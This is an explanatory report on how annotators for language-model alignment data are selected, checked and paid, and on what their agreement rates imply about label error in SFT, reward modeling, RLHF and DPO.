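# Annotator expertise, agreement and label noise in alignment data

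## What are alignment labels, and when is one wrong?

A large language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from answering a question helpfully and safely, so developers train the model further on data produced for this purpose by annotators, also called labelers or raters. Annotators write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Some are crowd workers, hired from the general public and not required to know the subject. Others are expert annotators, with training or professional experience in the subject of the prompt (the text the model has to answer). Who the annotators are, what they know, how much they agree and how often they err may all affect the finished model.

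### Demonstrations and preference pairs

A demonstration is a prompt and an answer that a person wrote for the model to imitate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts as prompts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. He also wrote a summary: first date after three years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified, what to bring? The post and his summary make one demonstration.

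A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. Two OpenAI models also summarized the post. One summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl the man met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. The other mentions that this is his first ever date, that he will cycle to the beach and that he is nervous and excited. An annotator produces a label by reading both and picking one, and two careful readers could easily pick differently. The man's own summary, used as the demonstration, also has a flaw, because it leaves out that he had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date with her.

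### How training uses them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations. It minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the written answer, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ in reply to $x$. The model in training goes by the name of policy. The loss rewards imitation of every demonstration, good or bad, and Stiennon and colleagues objected that it draws no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms.

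Preference pairs need a further step, because a label gives only an order and training needs a number. A reward model supplies the number: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it. If two answers to a prompt have the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

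$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2).$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are scores that nobody observes, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

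Developers fit the reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Suppose that the reward model puts the better answer 2 points ahead. With the right label this pair adds 0.13 to the loss; with the label reversed it adds 2.13. The more confident a correct reward model is, the harder a wrong label pulls against it.

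In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then learns to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

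*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for about 33,000. For the comparisons, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. An annotator who mistakenly ranks the best of nine answers last therefore mislabels eight pairs.

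Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: for any reward $r$, the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

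where $\pi_r$ is that best policy. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $h(x,y)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities of the answer $y$: the one under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the one under the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

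$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $h$ in place of $r_\phi$. Here $h$ acts as an implicit reward, and training raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. Each pair's weight in the update depends on how wrongly the implicit rewards order it. Rafailov and colleagues included this weighting because a naive version without it could make the model degenerate. However, the weighting can give a mislabeled pair more weight than a correctly labeled one. Once the policy has learned to put the better answer 2 points ahead in implicit reward, a correctly labeled pair gets a weight of 0.12, and the same pair with its label reversed gets 0.88.

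### Wrong by what standard?

None of these losses includes a check on whether a label is right. To call a label wrong, a researcher has to compare it with something else, and what researchers use varies between studies.

The researchers' own judgment is one such reference. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. By that definition, a labeler who disagreed with them was wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, states that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

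An expert's label is a natural standard when the answer depends on a fact, such as the dose of a drug. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a preference noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, and give preferences from domain experts as their example of ground truth. But experts make mistakes too, and it is less clear who would count as an expert on whether a reply is too chatty.

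Other studies ask several annotators and take the majority vote. If every pair has a true answer and three annotators each miss it 16% of the time, independently of one another, their majority misses it only about 7% of the time. But annotators may also disagree because they want different things. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes as ground truth the share of a population that prefers an answer, so a pair can have a true value of 60%, and a vote with the other 40% is not an error. The majority in a small group of annotators can also differ from the majority in the population. If the population splits 60/40, the majority of five randomly chosen annotators picks the less popular answer 32% of the time.

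The last common reference is a gold reward model, a reward model that experimenters treat as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one in place of human labelers because collecting enough human labels was too expensive. Gao and colleagues trained one with 11 billion parameters on human preferences, then corrupted its labels at chosen rates. They also used it to measure the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beats a baseline's, in their case the model before preference training. The noise rate in such an experiment is known exactly, unlike in any study of human labels. However, the gold model's labels are correct only by definition, since it learned from human labels that contain errors.

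For one of the corruptions in that study, Gao and colleagues drew some labels at random from a Bradley-Terry formula, so that the answer with the higher gold score usually won but sometimes lost. They counted every label that favored the lower-scoring answer as noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will sometimes choose that answer, 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1. Such a label is therefore an error if the standard is the gold model's ranking, but an ordinary draw if the standard is the Bradley-Terry model, from which the training loss is derived.

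The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from a reference, so it has no definite meaning until that reference is stated. This also applies to injected noise, meaning labels that experimenters flip on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in existing datasets with probability $p$. Their reference is the original label, including any errors. If a share $e$ of the original labels was already wrong, random flipping brings the total share of wrong labels to $e + p - 2ep$. If 16% were wrong at the start, a nominal noise rate of 30% means that about 36% are wrong after flipping.

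### What agreement implies about error

Most real datasets come with no gold standard, and the only sign of trouble is that annotators disagree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can flatter them. Two people who each mark 90% of answers as safe, without reading any, will agree on 82% of them by luck. Kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definition for two annotators, Cohen's kappa:

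$$\kappa = \frac{A - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $A$ is the agreement rate and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if the two labeled independently, each with their usual frequencies. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement. By the same guide's rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

How many individual mistakes lie behind a given agreement rate? The answer below is arithmetic worked out here, not a finding of the papers cited, but the model under it is an old one. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) describes it as the one-coin model: each worker gives the correct label with one fixed probability, whatever the true label is. Suppose that two annotators each err at rate $e$, independently, on a choice between two answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

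$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If the labels are balanced, so that each of the two options is correct half the time, then $p_e = 1/2$ and

$$\kappa = 2A - 1 = (1-2e)^2, \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Rounded to 73%, this gives $\kappa = 0.46$ and an individual error rate of about 16%. An agreement rate of 63% gives $\kappa = 0.26$ and about 24.5%. The error rate is well below the disagreement rate because either person's mistake is enough to produce a disagreement. (The algebra would equally allow an error rate of 84%, so one has to assume that annotators do better than a coin toss.)

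Some papers treat the rate of disagreement as the rate of error. Gao and colleagues report that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In that study, 58 people, mostly graduate students whom it counts as experts, voted on chatbots' answers. Pairs of them agreed on 81% of votes when ties were excluded and 63% when ties were included. The 19 to 37% appears to be 100 minus these figures, which would make it a rate of disagreement among these voters, not an error rate among crowd workers. Under the simple model, 81% agreement implies an individual error rate of about 11%. The two-choice formula does not apply to the 63%, because a tie is a third option. If wrong votes split evenly between the other two options, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 22%.

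For two annotators with different error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the same reasoning gives

$$2A - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Suppose that a crowd worker agrees with an expert on 73% of pairs. If the expert is never wrong, the crowd worker errs on 27%. If the expert errs on 5%, the crowd worker's error rate falls to about 24%, and the expert's errors account for the rest of the disagreement. In the summarization study, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the researchers err on 16% of pairs and the labelers on only 10%, even though the researchers' judgment defines a good summary. The 73% has a standard error of 4 points, which is large enough to be consistent with equal error rates, so the difference may be due to chance. The model may also be too simple.

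Three assumptions carry the calculation, and each can fail in real data.

- **Every pair has one true answer.** Imagine instead that nobody makes mistakes, but that 16% of people have the minority taste on every pair. Two randomly chosen annotators will again agree 73% of the time. The agreement rate alone cannot tell error from taste.
- **Errors are independent and equally likely on every item.** *Snorkel* (2017) lists both conditions among the assumptions of the Dawid-Skene model, the classical model of crowd workers. If a misleading feature, such as length, fools both annotators on a tenth of the pairs, they agree there and are wrong. A 73% agreement rate then hides an error rate of about 27%, not 16%.
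- **Labels are balanced.** Shuffling the order of the two answers makes this roughly true for preference pairs. It often fails for judgments such as safe or unsafe, and kappa then no longer equals $2A - 1$.

Later evidence tests these assumptions, especially whether disagreement reflects error and whether annotators' errors are random or systematic. Systematic errors recur because they depend on features of the prompt or the answers. For now, 16% is best read as the error rate that 73% agreement would imply if the simplest model were true.

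## How are annotators selected, and does screening change the model?

The labelers behind InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate had passed a screening test before OpenAI hired them. There is little evidence that the test made the model better, and one of OpenAI's own figures suggests otherwise. An improvement is still plausible, because the test could exclude careless or insensitive candidates, which would improve the labels and in turn the model trained on them.

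### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It lists four criteria for choosing among the candidates.

1. Agreement on sensitive text. The researchers marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political, and measured how often a candidate flagged the same ones.
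2. Agreement on rankings. Candidates ranked several answers to real users' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own rankings.
3. Written answers. Candidates replied to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
4. Self-assessment. Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

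The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The self-assessment had no cutoff, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results. An outsider therefore can't tell how much each criterion counted and can't repeat the selection exactly.

A 75% cutoff is also demanding. In the earlier summarization study, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs, so a typical researcher could have failed a similar test, though summaries are a different task. Chance also affects who passes. On a test of 100 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement is 70% would reach 75% about one time in six, and one whose long-run agreement is 80% would miss it about one time in eleven.

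None of the four criteria measures subject knowledge, so a candidate could do well on all of them and still be unable to tell a correct answer about medicine or programming from a wrong one. To deal with this, the researchers generally told labelers, once hired, to skip items they lacked the expertise for. Of the nineteen labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and 37% had a master's degree but none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. By this report's definitions, they were crowd workers, although well-educated and carefully chosen ones.

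OpenAI influenced the labels through guidance as well as selection. Its researchers wrote the instructions, revised them during the project, and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer different answers to the same prompt at each stage.

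At least one of InstructGPT's quirks may come from the instructions given to labelers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. If they were right, careful labelers can pass on a fault by following their instructions, and a stricter screening test would not remove it.

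### Did the model depend on who labeled?

To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its own labelers, OpenAI hired a second group through the same vendors, without the screening test. These held-out labelers judged the finished models but produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

That is good evidence that people outside the original team could see the improvement, but weak evidence about screening, because the comparison was so lopsided. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 had not been trained on demonstrations or preference pairs, so a model trained on somewhat worse labels might well have beaten it too.

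The other test used reward models. The researchers split the training labelers into five groups with about the same amount of data each, trained a reward model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had left out each group once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of labelers in the left-out group, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the groups they were trained on. If each labeler errs on 16% of pairs, as the simple model in the previous section implies, even a perfect judge of the better answer would match only 84% of the labels.

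The small loss of 2.8 points suggests that a reward model learns a little that is specific to particular labelers and a good deal that carries over to others. But OpenAI had screened all five groups with the same test, selecting labelers who agreed with its researchers, which probably also made them more like one another. The experiment does not show how well a reward model trained on their data would predict the preferences of an unscreened labeler.

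The agreement rates are harder to reconcile with the idea that screening produced better labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened training labelers. The gap is too large for those margins to explain. Under the simple model, the unscreened labelers would err on 13% of pairs and the screened ones on 16%.

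The screened labelers' lower agreement probably doesn't mean that the test selected worse annotators, because agreement depends on the items and the instructions as well as on the people. If the unscreened group mostly compared models that differed a lot in quality, they would have agreed more often whatever their skill. They also worked only on evaluations, where the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, while the training labelers had produced their preference data under instructions that put helpfulness first. People chosen for noticing sensitive content may also see more considerations in each answer, and so have more to disagree about. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that the labelers' agreement with each other can't be used as proof that the screening worked.

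The test measured labelers' agreement with the researchers, not with one another. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, a labeler exactly at the 75% cutoff errs on a quarter of pairs, and two such labelers who err independently would agree only 62.5% of the time. To reach 72.6% with independent errors, each would have to match the researchers on about 84% of pairs. Either the successful candidates were well above the cutoff, or they tended to differ from the researchers on the same items. In the second case, the reward model would learn the view those labelers shared.

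Isolating the effect of screening would require screened and unscreened annotators from the same vendor to label the same prompts and answers, under the same instructions and in the same quantity. Two models trained identically, one on each set of labels, could then be compared directly. OpenAI's unscreened labelers supplied no training labels, so there was no second model to compare with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT results show that preferences carry over from one group of paid contractors to another, but they leave open whether screening on the four criteria was worth its cost.

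### A looser screen and a stricter one

When Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless in 2022, it did not filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, except to ban a few whose data was very poor, according to the developers' account quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). The developers chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking.

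This is a reasonable bet if workers err independently, because a reward model fitted to many labels can average out their errors. Averaging does little to correct mistakes that workers share. For example, if most of them mistake a confident tone for competence, hiring more people from the same pool adds more labels with the same error.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that learns helpfulness and harmlessness from separate labels, used a much stricter procedure. The researchers worked with a local annotation firm and began with about 200 candidates. Candidates had to be proficient in English and match at least 90% of an answer key written by the researchers, and 70 passed. The firm's quality team then reviewed every batch of labels before the researchers inspected at least a tenth of it. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels they checked, and at least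 two of them had to approve any rejection. They did not require full agreement, which they considered unaffordable and likely to add their own biases.

The crowd workers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness labels and 67% of safety labels, which is less than one would expect after such a filter. If two people each match the researchers on 90% of pairs and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on 82%. Perhaps the items in the answer key were easier than the real work. Inspectors may also approve labels they would not have chosen themselves when two answers are about equally good, so a 90% approval rate may correspond to a much lower rate of agreement between people who label separately.

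The form of the question also mattered. When the team asked for one overall preference instead of separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, agreement among the crowd workers fell by five to seven points to 62%, and the average approval rate at inspection fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Anyone who compares two datasets by their agreement rates could easily mistake such a difference for a difference between workforces.

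### Selection depends on what the labels are for

OpenAI tested candidates against its researchers' judgment, and Anthropic mostly chose not to. The two companies may have wanted different things from their annotators, so this difference doesn't show that either was careless. Coyne names three roles annotators can have: extension, evidence and authority.

Suppose an annotator has to judge whether a joke about a religious festival is offensive. Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. The annotator should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Under evidence, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, such as whether a statement in the joke is true or what a community thinks of jokes like this one. Under authority, annotators belong to a representative group with some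 right to settle the matter, much like a jury or a small legislature. Their verdict counts because of who they are, whether or not there is a correct answer. For Coyne, this standing requires a random or representative group rather than a lone worker, and designers who agree to accept the group's decisions.

Each role calls for different people and different checks.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to select | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
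|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels, or agreement among annotators | One answer per item |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement among annotators | One answer per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share of annotators who chose each answer |
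| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Needs a moral argument about fairness |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The 75% cutoffs fit this reading, but the self-assessment fits evidence instead, because it is meant to select people who can recognize what would offend groups the researchers may know little about. If a candidate flags the festival joke when none of the researchers did, the agreement test lowers her score, while the self-assessment counts the same knowledge in her favor. Coyne calls such a conflict self-defeat.

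That judgment may be a little harsh by Coyne's own standards. He allows that designers can want annotators to reflect the community's view rather than the designers' first reaction, which makes the two roles compatible. OpenAI did say it wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. But if that was the purpose, selecting for agreement with the researchers still conflicts with it, because that test counts against candidates who notice what the researchers missed.

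Coyne considers Anthropic's procedure closer to evidence because it left annotators free to apply their own understanding. But the developers also mixed their own opinions into the labels by discussing hard cases with workers in a running Slack channel. Coyne suspects that vague instructions account for some of the disagreement between annotators, too. Labelers told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could follow company policy, their own conscience or the standards of their community, and they will choose differently. He proposes splitting the task into separate dimensions and designing the selection of annotators for each. For example, doctors could judge whether a medical answer is accurate, and a representative sample of the public could judge whether its tone is acceptable.

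Screening could be tested by training matched models on screened and unscreened labels and having people compare them. If the judges were the researchers who wrote the screening test, the screened model would almost automatically have an advantage, because its labels came from people chosen for sharing the researchers' views. A representative sample of users might prefer the other model. For factual questions, an expert would be a better judge than either group. A win rate from such an experiment would mean little unless the experimenters stated whose preferences the model was supposed to learn.

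### Checking annotators after hiring

Screening happens once, and annotators can tire or start to cut corners later. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe current practice as an honor code combined with cumbersome checks by experts. How many checks would be enough? An overlapping team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked this out with a simple model of effort. On a share $\eta$ of the pairs, the annotator reads carefully and picks each answer as often as the population would. On the rest the annotator tosses a coin. The company wants to find out $\eta$, and has an inspector label some of the same pairs. The two labels then match with probability

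$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,\bar{c}}{2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average over all pairs of $4\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Here $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ is the probability that the inspector does.

Less careful annotators are hard to detect when the answers are close in quality, because $\bar{c}$ is then tiny. If both probabilities are 90%, a fully careful annotator matches the inspector 82% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of pairs matches 76% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction takes about 440 inspected pairs. If both probabilities are 60%, the match rates are 52.0% and 51.6%, and the same test takes more than 100,000 pairs.

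Real datasets contain both clear and close pairs. For three public preference datasets, *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that an inspector needs to check between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator to reach a reasonably reliable verdict. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the inspector knows the population's true preferences. A fourth dataset, in which most pairs have a clear winner, requires far fewer checks. For the first three datasets, monitoring an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would take a few hundred inspections each week, and a company that can pay for those could hire the inspectors to label the data instead.

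The paper's alternative to an inspector is to show annotators some pairs twice. A careful annotator should usually give the same answer again, while one who answers at random will do so only half the time. Let $\delta$ be the probability that even a careful annotator decides at random the second time. The two answers then match with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta(1-\delta)$. This formula doesn't depend on the population's preferences, so it doesn't matter whether other people would choose differently. With $\delta$ at 10%, a fully careful annotator ($\eta = 1$) is consistent on 95% of repeated pairs and an 80% careful one ($\eta = 0.8$) on 86%, and about 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart. The method also works when only one person labels each pair, as was the case for most comparisons in InstructGPT's data, for reasons of cost. Annotators then can't be judged by their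 agreement with colleagues on the same items.

But the advantage depends on what lazy annotators do. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either is completely consistent and would get a perfect score. So would one who reads carefully but gets the same fact wrong both times. $\delta$ is also unlikely to be the same for every pair, because even a conscientious annotator may well change their mind on close calls. This brings back some of the difficulty the method was meant to avoid.

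A third way to check is to use golden questions, which are items with known answers that the company mixes in with the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives two requirements for them. Their answers should be highly certain because, as the first formula shows, a wrong label is strong evidence of inattention when all careful annotators would agree on the pair. They should also look like ordinary items, since an annotator who can recognize them can try hard only on those. The team used a reward model to help pick such questions from preference data, and tried them on workers recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. The questions revealed the workers' behavior better than the instructed manipulation check, a standard survey method in which respondents are told to choose a particular option to prove that they are reading.

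Both papers tie pay to the checks. The company can't observe effort directly, so it announces a contract, and the annotator then chooses how hard to work. The simplest contract pays a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the estimated effort passes a threshold. A linear contract instead pays in proportion to the measured quality. In the theoretical analysis, the company's payoff falls short of what it would get if it could observe effort perfectly. With the fixed bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checked items, and with linear pay it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would cut the first shortfall by a little more than half and the second by three quarters.

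Progress is this slow because annotators can slack off slightly, which is much harder to detect than not working at all. If they could only choose between working properly and not working, the shortfall under a fixed bonus would fall exponentially with $n$. But these rates apply when $n$ is large and leave out the constants, so they don't prove that linear pay is better for a company that can afford only 20 checks per worker.

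Such bonuses reward effort, which only helps with questions the annotator is able to answer. Golden questions need answers that are beyond doubt, so they tend to be easy. An attentive worker with no medical training can answer all of them correctly and earn the bonus, but still prefer a medical response that gives the wrong dose.

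## How far do annotators agree, and is disagreement error?

Bonuses and checks can make annotators careful, but careful annotators still disagree on between a fifth and two fifths of preference pairs in the studies below. Developers often resolve these disagreements by majority vote, which treats the outvoted label as a mistake. The most detailed study of the causes suggests that the outvoted label usually isn't a mistake, because most contested pairs differ in length, format or how they interpret an unclear prompt, and only a minority involve an error in an answer. But people also sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair twice, which differences in taste between people can't explain.

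### The measured rates

Most public preference datasets used to come with one label per pair, either from a single annotator or from a vote, so users could not see where annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released each annotator's labels for two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four of 189 people recruited through Prolific. Annotators marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five of roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States. These annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one.

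Newer figures come from smaller groups of annotators. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students with research interests in computer science to label 300 pairs of Chinese answers to prompts from across the university curriculum. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored facts about the user, measured how often people agree with their own earlier judgments.

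*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports 63% agreement among the annotators of the dialogue data that Anthropic collected in 2022. This description may be imprecise, because the same passage says OpenAI chose labelers who agreed with each other, while OpenAI's own paper describes a test of agreement with its researchers. The 63% may likewise be agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Agreement among the crowd workers would imply the error rate of about 24.5% from the first section, while agreement with the researchers would imply 37%, if the researchers' judgment is the standard.

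| Source | Who was compared | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | Summaries of Reddit posts | 77% agreement |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% agreement |
| The InstructGPT paper | Screened labelers with one another | Answers to users' prompts | 72.6% agreement |
| Lodoen and Orchard, on Anthropic's 2022 data | Annotators with one another, or possibly with researchers | Dialogues with an assistant | 63% agreement |
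| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Mostly graduate students, with one another | Chatbots' answers | 81% agreement without ties, 63% with ties |
| The Safe RLHF team | Crowd workers with one another | Helpfulness and safety of answers | 69% and 67% agreement |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | Answers to mostly real users' prompts | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
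| Zhang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | Three to five crowd workers per pair | Answers to mostly real users' prompts | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three doctoral students with one another | Chinese answers, ties allowed | 77% to 80% agreement |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Ten people with themselves, three days later | Answers to their own ChatGPT queries | 68% agreement |

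The last column is not a reliable way to rank these workforces, because agreement also depends on the response options annotators are given. Allowing ties lowers agreement, as the two figures from the MT-Bench study show. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, also notes that fine-grained rating scales produce more variable labels than an either-or choice.

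The two kappas measure something different again. Number MultiPref's five options from 1 (the first answer is significantly better) to 5 (the second is). Quadratic weighted kappa is then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator chose $i$ and another chose $j$ for the same pair, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. Two people who strongly prefer opposite answers are four steps apart, and so count 16 times as much as two people who are one step apart. Values of 0.268 and 0.389 are low, but one can't convert them into error rates with the earlier formula, which assumes a plain choice between two answers.

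An agreement rate also gives little information about which annotator differs from the others, or why. One of the three students in Jin and colleagues' study agreed with the other two on 77% and 79% of pairs, and with six language models on only 74% to 80%. The models agreed with one another on 90% to 96%. The student may have been careless or wanted something different from an answer. The models' agreement doesn't settle which, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

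### Disagreeing with oneself

A person's tastes probably change little within a few days, so having them label the same pair twice measures inconsistency more directly than comparing different people's labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about the participant. After three days, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called the answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

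The participants had asked these questions themselves, so nobody else could know better what they wanted. Even so, they departed from their first choice about a third of the time, a figure that includes switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. The sample is small, with 75 pairs from ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, even if we treat the pairs as independent. Strong preferences are plausibly steadier, but this study alone can't establish that.

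Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study with a similar result for other kinds of labels. Annotators in that study contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Repeats can help separate accident from taste. Suppose that each annotator has a settled preference on every pair and departs from it by accident at some fixed rate. Let $A$ be the agreement between two annotators, $A_{\text{self}}$ the agreement of an annotator with their own earlier label, and $S$ the share of pairs on which two annotators' settled preferences coincide. Then

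$$2S - 1 = \frac{2A - 1}{2A_{\text{self}} - 1}.$$

The rate at which two annotators agree doesn't, by itself, show whether their disagreements are lasting or accidental. For example, if two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each makes the same choice 90% of the time when shown a pair again, their settled preferences match on only 79% of pairs, and most of their disagreement is lasting. With the same 73% agreement but only 75% self-consistency, their settled preferences match on 96% of pairs, and nearly all of their disagreement is accidental.

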